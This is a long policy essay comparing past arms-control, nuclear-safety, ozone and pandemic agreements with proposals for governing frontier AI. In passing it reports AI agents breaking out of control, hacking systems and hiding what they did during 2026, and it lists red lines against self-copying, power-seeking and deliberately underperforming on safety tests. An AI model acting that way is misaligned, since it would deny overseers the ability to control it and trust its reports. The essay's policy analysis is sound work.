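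President Truman sent Bernard Baruch to present a stricter version at the UN that June. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet counterproposal, the Gromyko Plan, put disarmament first and controls afterwards. The UN commission gave up in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test, although the General Assembly did not formally dissolve it until 1952.

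The two sides argued over the order of steps because it determined who would be exposed in the meantime. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way to tell whether the Soviets were building some. The Soviets were in fact building them, with the help of spies at Los Alamos.

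Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The American and Soviet governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan. Oppenheimer later called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical proposals, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical".

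Fear got the plan onto the UN's agenda but did not persuade either side to take the first risk. The RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They also think rivals would not accept an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. Beijing would see an agreement to freeze frontier models where they are now as doing that.

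Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while companies develop most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth less to a state once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so a state may never feel that it has enough. They did see one advantage today, which is that the great powers know more about each other and have less opposed interests than Washington and Moscow did. They wrote that in 2021, and several years of chip controls have made it less convincing.

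### After the Cuban crisis

The Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962, and some messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Both agreements were narrow. The test ban left out underground explosions because the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the Americans wanted at least seven. Each side could detect tests in the air from a distance, so the diplomats banned only the kinds of tests they could check. The two sides had been negotiating since 1958, and the crisis gave their leaders a reason to finish. Parents were also worried about radioactive fallout in milk, a harm that was already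 happening.

The hotline and the test ban lasted partly because neither superpower had to give up much for them. Both kept testing underground, and the world eventually produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes a more hopeful lesson from the later SALT arms talks. Those agreements did little to shrink arsenals, but they showed that bitter rivals could cooperate and prepared the way for treaties that did reduce them.

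The hotline proved useful during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the ship. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, but a government using the US–China incident channel may not know where its companies' AI agents are.

An AI version of the test ban would cover only activities that outsiders can detect. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but a dangerous experiment inside it may look like any other computing job.

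### Reactors in return for inspection

In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. His "Atoms for Peace" proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 with fewer powers than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted. It owned no mines, and by then geologists had found that uranium was too common for anyone to control at the source.

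The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they gained access to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave governments that renounced the bomb something in return, such as reactors and training. It also suited the superpowers. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and his colleagues argue the treaty became possible only when Washington and Moscow could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan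 also reduced their need for a bomb.

The bargain had a serious flaw, because some countries used civil nuclear help to make weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

Verification was weak at first and improved because the IAEA needed it to. Summerscales writes that Soviet leaders resisted inspections on their soil for decades, until satellites, seismic monitors and air sampling made it possible to watch nuclear activities from outside. Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs, started a programme in the 1960s to develop verification instruments, and all IAEA inspectors now train there. So an AI agreement need not wait for a perfect way to verify it, provided somebody has the job of improving the methods.

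Hatz's review also covers a more optimistic view of verification. Mauricio Baker thinks checking AI agreements might become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and start developing their methods early. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries whose AI rules met an international agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The supply of these chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters agree to control.

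The chip bargain would not contain every danger. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and a model's published weights spread more easily than any nuclear material or technology. Civil and dangerous uses are also harder to separate. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, but a model that helps a hospital diagnose infections may also help somebody grow a pathogen.

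Political support is another problem. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did not mention an AI agency. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 did show some appetite, but neither the United States nor China signed it. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

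### How the bomb became hard to give up

The chance to do without nuclear weapons did not come back after the 1940s. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) attributes this to two features of the bomb.

The first is early disagreement. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, and some wanted a world government, but others did not think it threatened all of humanity or called for extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances had built their plans around nuclear weapons, and removing them had become difficult. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and by the time they understand them, too much depends on it.

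Many people believe that nuclear weapons have made war between great powers rarer, but would make such a war far worse. The chance of one in any given year may be low, so each government can reasonably decide to leave things as they are. If the chance is 1% a year, a president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, but over a century the risk is about 63%. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people alive now get most of the benefit while later generations bear much of the expected harm.

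Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, adds that nuclear weapons have become part of how the states that own them see themselves, so disarmament threatens their identity as well as their defences. This is difficult to test. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, which seems to count against the claim, but it had only six complete bombs and no alliance that relied on them. Its case therefore also fits the idea that a technology is easier to give up before much depends on it.

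The lock-in argument was written mainly about nuclear weapons and applies more tentatively to AI. Its condition about disagreement fits AI very well. AI also offers large benefits now in exchange for a risk that may look small at each step. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung earns them much more money, but the ladder explodes and kills everyone if anybody reaches the top, and no one knows where the top is.

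Nuclear danger lasts as long as the weapons do, while the danger from AI might pass once researchers learn to make systems reliably do what people intend. Lock-in would then matter much less. That research may be slow and uneven, though, and a method that works on one generation of models could fail on the next.

If the argument applies to AI, the timing of the first agreement matters more than its strength. By the time experts agree, hospitals, armies and tax revenues may already depend on the systems that governments want to restrain.

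### Chernobyl and the duty to report

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. On 26 September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and it took effect a month later, after only three states had accepted it.

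Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must report any accident at a listed type of facility if the release could matter for another country's radiological safety. According to the IAEA, the state must give the agency and the states that may be affected the time, place and nature of the accident, along with other data needed to assess it. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

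Governments could move this fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, which gave the drafters a starting point. The duty to report also requires almost nothing of a state until it has an accident. Governments took much longer to agree on how to run reactors safely. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl.

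The notification convention has survived for similar reasons. The IAEA already had the staff to run it, and they had other work to do between accidents. A government that hides a large radioactive release is likely to be found out, because wind carries the material to neighbouring countries. Nuclear companies had little reason to object, because an accident in one country turns people against reactors in other countries too.

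This is the nearest precedent for reporting AI incidents, and it makes the response to the events of summer 2026 look slow. Governments had a treaty five months after Chernobyl, whereas more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, nine governments had said that they saw value in timely reports. The comparison is a little unfair, since Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months and contaminated much of Europe, while the Hugging Face intrusion did little damage. AI also had no equivalent of the IAEA with guidelines already written.

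Even a well-drafted AI convention would have no equivalent of the Swedish monitors that detected fallout from Chernobyl. An escaped AI agent leaves no radioactive cloud, and it can run on any rented server, whereas governments know where their reactors are.

The convention does offer a way to handle military secrets. Reporting is voluntary for accidents it does not cover, such as those involving weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report such accidents. Governments could similarly begin an AI agreement by requiring reports only on commercial developers' systems and keeping reports on military systems voluntary, although the requirement would then not cover some of the most dangerous systems.

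### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. Governments had been discussing the problem for years when British scientists reported in 1985 that a large hole was opening over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the hole only after the signing, so governments acted on incomplete evidence, as they would have to do with AI.

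Fear of skin cancer helped to start the agreement, but its design explains why it grew stronger as the alarm faded:

- **Substitutes.** DuPont, the largest producer, was developing replacements and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. American companies already faced restrictions at home, so they preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors.
- **Trade.** Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the protocol. As more countries joined, the rest lost suppliers and customers, so staying out became more expensive.
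- **Money and time.** Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay the added cost of switching, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals without negotiating a new treaty, and expert panels regularly advise them on whether to do so. In 1990 they replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

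The Montreal Protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Checking worked because anyone with the right instrument can measure CFCs in the air.

The protocol's trade measures in particular helped turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is the effect supporters of AI agreements want. Washington's controls on AI chips work differently, because a Chinese company can't gain access to the best chips by adopting stricter safety rules, so the controls give China no reason to change its behavior.

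CFCs differ from frontier AI most clearly in having substitutes. They were a small part of most economies, and other chemicals could cool a refrigerator just as well, but nobody has a replacement for frontier AI that offers the same benefits without the danger. Also, no government thought CFCs would give it power over its rivals, so a country that gave them up early risked only some money.

### Pandemics

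Health officials often complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments promise reforms during an outbreak and cut budgets after it. Some reforms do last. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations, which now require them to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding a possible international emergency. These rules did not prevent COVID-19, which by WHO's estimate led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

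Governments agreed in late 2021 to negotiate a new treaty, and WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. They had put off the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). The members missed their May 2026 target and gave themselves another year.

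Developing countries want vaccines, tests and treatments in return for quickly sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. But richer countries have argued for anonymous access to the sequences. Nobody could then tell which companies had used them, so no company could be held to a promise to share its vaccine, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

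The talks continue without much urgency. In September 2026 a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries. Negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The same month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a warning about delay from one of the agreement's architects.

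The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November with "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and three more rounds will follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Even then, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to take effect.

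I think this is the most discouraging of the four histories for anyone who hopes a disaster would produce a strong AI agreement. Almost everyone alive remembers COVID-19, yet five years after negotiations began, no treaty is in force. The talks have still survived the loss of public interest and the United States' departure from WHO. WHO has staff to draft texts and an annual assembly that expects a result.

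Poorer countries would probably have less bargaining power over AI than they do over pandemics. A new virus may appear anywhere, and vaccine makers need samples of it, so a country could delay a vaccine by withholding them. Poorer countries could offer developers of frontier models incident reports and a market, but most have nothing they could withhold to delay the next model.

### Which AI agreements have the same features?

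The successful agreements offered benefits to states that might otherwise have stayed out, and they let others check what members did. They also had a permanent staff and left the industry with a way to make money. No AI agreement has all four of these features.

| Agreement | Benefit of joining | Checks | Permanent staff | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civil nuclear technology | Inspections | IAEA | Could sell reactors abroad |
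| Notification convention | Early warning | Radiation monitors in other countries | IAEA | Little cost |
| Montreal Protocol | Money and extra time | Reported data and air measurements | Ozone Secretariat | Could sell substitutes |
| Pandemic Agreement | Vaccines and tests, on terms still in dispute | Still in dispute | WHO | Duties still in dispute |
| EU duties on AI developers | None for countries outside the EU | Documents and model evaluations | AI Office | Most large developers signed the code; Meta refused |
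| UN scientific panel | Shared knowledge | No commitments to check | UN digital office | No commitments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Training and access | None among its main planned functions | In preparation | Support for open-source AI |
| US–China incident channel | Warning of accidents | Each side's own records | None yet | No federal duty on American developers to report |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol combined benefits with checks. Under the first, a government that wanted help with nuclear reactors had to accept inspections. Under the second, a government that wanted funding had to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. AI agreements currently keep benefits and checks separate. China's organisation offers training but doesn't test models, while the EU can examine models but has no benefits to offer a government in Africa or Asia. Belfield's chip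 agreement would combine the two, but so far it is only an academic proposal.

The AI industry has partly accepted the idea of common rules. The developers that have called for a slowdown resemble the American CFC makers, who could accept limits as long as their competitors faced them too. But DuPont could replace CFCs with other products and keep its customers. A frontier developer that agreed to stop at some level of capability would give up the product it expects to earn the most from.

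## Should diplomacy on frontier AI rest on catastrophic risk?

Fear prompted the nuclear and ozone agreements, but they lasted because they also offered technology or money to the governments that joined. People who want an AI agreement disagree about how much fear can achieve. Some would emphasize the risk of human extinction and negotiate limits on development. Others would start with a few prohibitions, with present harms and access to AI, or with draft plans that governments could adopt after a disaster. The American government objects to global governance of AI in principle, which is a problem for all these proposals.

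### Lead with the threat to everyone

Supporters of a treaty argue that a government that stopped its companies from building stronger models would give up economic growth and perhaps military power. They think it might accept those losses to prevent its own destruction, but not to make hiring software fairer.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People would keep the AI applications they already have. Because the members would not trust each other, much of the design deals with verifying compliance.

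The idea of basing AI diplomacy on catastrophic risk is as old as the Bletchley summit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Under another proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a core group of countries could begin without the rest and would prohibit any AI that posed an extreme risk until adequate safeguards existed.

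In October 2025 the campaign turned to the public with a one-sentence statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that the work could be done safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supported it. They included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

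If a ban is conditional, somebody has to decide when the condition is met. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on weapons, emissions and the ozone layer and found none that spelled out how members would know it had achieved its purpose. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. The United States used such a clause to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although many states don't recognise its departure.

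Finke finds fault with all the obvious conditions for lifting limits on AI:

- An expiry date is easy to check, but AI may be no safer when it arrives. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could also spend the last months preparing to race.
- Several years without accidents would be some evidence of safety, but only for the weaker systems then in use. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an accident.
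- A council of scientists could judge the risk directly, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent its verdict.

He settles on a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would write conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. Since an extension also needs agreement, a government that wanted to race again could apparently reject both the conditions and the extension, then wait for the limits to end.

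The main objection to a treaty is that the two governments it needs most don't want one. Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will does not exist. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek republication of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of development for now, because each side thinks it must overtake the other.

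Supporters reply that political will can change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the campaign's own poll, in which 64% agreed with the superintelligence statement and 5% supported the status quo. The American election polls are a reason for caution, since many people who agree with such statements base their vote on prices. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

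### Ask rivals for a short list

Supporters of red lines think rivals can agree to rule out a few outcomes that nobody wants while disagreeing about everything else. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not.

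The signatories did not say what the red lines should be. Many of them, including senior Chinese scientists, had signed an earlier statement that did. It ruled out systems that copy themselves, seek power, launch cyberattacks on their own or deliberately do badly on safety tests. Leaving out such a list probably attracted more signatures, but it left diplomats with the hard task of agreeing on one.

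By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines. At a summit in Barbados that November, António Guterres was still asking them to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris text, which nine governments and nine companies had launched earlier that month. He wanted access to markets to depend on accepting its principles.

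The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, offers a more detailed short list in *The Essential Convergence*, launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Its president, Sundeep Waslekar, argues that governments with very different politics are already writing similar rules for the worst dangers. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), governments could turn these rules into a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks without creating a central regulator. Members would test models before release and keep a shared register of dangerous incidents. Free Press Journal adds that companies would have about 72 hours to report a serious incident.

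The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) gives examples of this convergence. South Korean rules and Chinese standards both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations, and New York requires companies to report incidents within about 72 hours. But the overlap is smaller than these examples suggest. Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing, mainly for cybersecurity, and rejects compulsory licensing. Waslekar's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations is ten to a hundred times the European Union's. The Geneva Centre also co-hosted the launch, so it is hardly neutral.

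Governments that build no frontier models may find another part of the proposal more useful. Waslekar's group thinks they can practise "demand-side governance" by using their markets, public purchasing, energy and minerals to bargain over safety. ICT4Peace reports that speakers at the launch discussed using this leverage to keep dangerous models out. India could plausibly do so, but a small country with few minerals and little market power would need partners.

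Dario Amodei's first proposal to the Security Council was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The ban would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing such weapons by any method. The verification, common tests and incident reports he also asked for would add more.

Critics can fairly say that governments themselves do some of the things on these lists of risks. Waslekar's four extreme risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The Geneva Centre notes that hostile states already use frontier models to automate cyberattacks. A government may fear such attacks and still want to be able to carry them out.

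The best reply is to shorten the list of risks. ICT4Peace wrote in its launch note that the compact should prevent two "ultimate dangers", AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control. The Geneva Centre's article uses nearly the same phrase for all four risks. The shorter list is easier to defend because almost no government would gain from either outcome. Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre and so has a stake in the proposal, argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He notes that states have recently agreed on a cybercrime convention and an ocean treaty despite their disputes.

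### Start with what AI already does to people

Others think warnings of extinction are a poor basis for diplomacy because the evidence is thin, the companies issuing them may profit, and the warnings encourage a race. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) calls apocalyptic claims unproven and reports a suspicion that leading firms want rules that protect their dominance, or want their executives installed as gatekeepers. African countries mostly buy frontier models instead of building them, but may suffer more than their share of the fraud, disinformation and lost jobs the models cause.

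In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argues more narrowly that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD chief of staff objects to the choice of guests for a Security Council briefing. Apart from member states' representatives, the speakers included no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society. The briefing also left out AI's effects on work and inequality, which the writer thinks can be as serious as losing control of AI agents. The dispute is partly about who defines the danger. Yoshua Bengio, the only guest from outside the industry, named three threats, according to Xinhua: misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power.

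People who share some of these doubts often prefer to build on existing institutions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that strengthening the weak, overlapping bodies that already deal with AI is the most realistic course, given the rivalry between states. Trager is more alarmed about the danger but also proposes a fairly ordinary standards organisation, modelled on the boards that govern world finance. The former OECD official foresees a practical problem with that model. The Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, works because its members do roughly the same job at home, but few countries have an AI ministry.

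One objection to putting access and present harms first is that governments have already tried it. The Paris and New Delhi summits produced mostly voluntary schemes that didn't address misuse or loss of control. Rules for products already on sale also wouldn't cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory during testing.

Defenders of a broad agenda can answer that it produced the UN scientific panel, which then warned about loss of control. They are less opposed to safety rules than their criticisms suggest. The Mail & Guardian commentator thinks voluntary commitments cannot contain the security problem, and the IPS Journal writer wants mandatory risk registers and an emergency mechanism. Experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings distract readers from present harms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what summits discuss first and who gets to speak.

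### Have the plans ready

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues think none of these appeals will work under present conditions. They wrote *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) for the think tank Chatham House in March, before the summer's incidents. In their account, the United States has no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, and China cannot let outsiders examine its companies' model weights and training. Other governments worry about losing access to the technology and have too little money to check the developers. Britain's first £100 million for its AI institute, meant to last two years, was less than the large laboratories spend in a week.

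A disaster could briefly change these calculations, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol. American-led drafters had finished a text years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. An AI draft would have separate parts, so negotiators could use whichever fitted the crisis. It would also contain agreed red lines, and crossing one would trigger a set procedure, such as mandatory reporting.

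They also want governments to give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and a budget to match. Developers would need procedures for shutting models down, and governments would need private channels for communicating with one another.

Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* raises the most serious objection to this plan. Regulators usually learn from failure, as they did with aircraft and medicines, but some AI failures might leave no second chance. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that they don't want a crisis and are only preparing for one. That is a fair answer for a power cut or a market crash, but not for a disaster from which we couldn't recover.

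Their plan also requires states to agree on the main obligations while the treaty is still a draft. If Washington and Beijing are as far apart as the paper claims, they may not manage that either. But drafting commits a government to much less than signing does, and officials can explore positions that their leaders haven't approved. Kigali was an easier case, though, because the Montreal Protocol already had members, staff and money.

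In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) of Chatham House urged Britain in December to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control over AI, and said it needed the support of the United States and China.

### Washington's objection

The American government objects to the kind of institution most of these plans require. Its AI Action Plan, as quoted by Transformer, supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but criticizes many international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation or foreign cultural agendas, or for reflecting the influence of Chinese companies. On this view, a global body would be slow, give rivals a say over American firms, and duplicate powers Washington already has. In mid-September, Trump claimed "enormous" criminal and regulatory powers over the industry and said the only control AI needed was a strong and smart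 president, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*.

This argument has some merit. Washington made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models in June, and no UN body could have acted as fast. But American law can't make a Chinese developer report an accident, and Trager lists China's Tencent among the companies whose agents have hacked into computer systems. Washington's answer is to deal with Beijing directly. That would suit supporters of a short list of prohibitions, who need the two governments to agree on it and could invite others later. It would not satisfy African governments that want a say through the UN.

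### What the disagreement turns on

In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI diplomacy, cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years. Spread evenly, that would be about 1.4 to 2.9% in a four-year presidential term, a risk that a leader could easily leave to a successor. But Hinton did not say the risk was evenly spread, and a system that could improve itself might concentrate it into a few years. In the incidents of 2026, agents broke out and hid what they did, but this gives little idea how often such behaviour would end in catastrophe. The estimate matters most for limits on development, because testing and incident reports are a small enough burden to be worthwhile at much lower odds.

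The evidence on whether fear leads to restraint or to racing is mixed. Either response can be rational, depending on how much danger a second racer adds. Trump answered the September warnings by writing that whoever wins AI wins, but within two weeks he had agreed with Xi Jinping to set up an incident channel. So far, fear has led the two governments to talk while they race. The wording of a warning may also matter, since a president has less reason to hurry if told "nobody will control this" than if told "whoever builds this will control everything".

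Supporters of a short list are also counting on narrow agreements to grow. Miailhe cites the 1985 Vienna Convention, which set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and gave members only shared definitions and a place to compare data. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole weeks later, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. The Geneva Centre says that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow steps. These are all successes, however, and people tend to forget the narrow agreements that never grew. Limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons continued through several treaties, the last of which has now expired. The 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons by the United States and China had no staff or regular meetings to support it, and the two governments have so far published nothing that builds on it.

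There is more evidence on crises. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, examined when warning shots had led to international agreements. COVID-19 is the only case it shares with Chatham House.

| Event | Harm across borders | Bodies already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | None | International Atomic Energy Agency | No treaty; plant reviews for countries that ask |
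| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | The same agency, with experts both blocs trusted | Two conventions in five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank failures in all major economies | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Financial Stability Board; tougher capital rules |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | 200,000 computers in 100 countries | None with authority over it | Little beyond clearer norms |
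| COVID-19 | Millions of deaths | World Health Organization, without powers to enforce | A treaty that is not yet in force |

Governments acted most forcefully where the harm crossed borders and a competent body already existed. These conditions are not always enough. During COVID-19, governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The size of an accident is also a poor guide to the response. Fukushima, in 2011, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Both sets of cases are small, and the researchers chose famous ones, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The financial crisis also shows that poorer countries can suffer from a lack of preparation yet have little influence on the rules that follow.

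The summer of 2026 fits the pattern. The known victims included an American company and an Australian government website, and no international body had the job of responding. Governments issued appeals and made non-binding promises.

Three Mile Island suggests that even a small accident can lead to cooperation on safety. Afterwards the American nuclear industry paid for an institute that inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used the institute as the model for an international association. AI developers could copy that arrangement without a treaty and without asking the US government to accept global governance.
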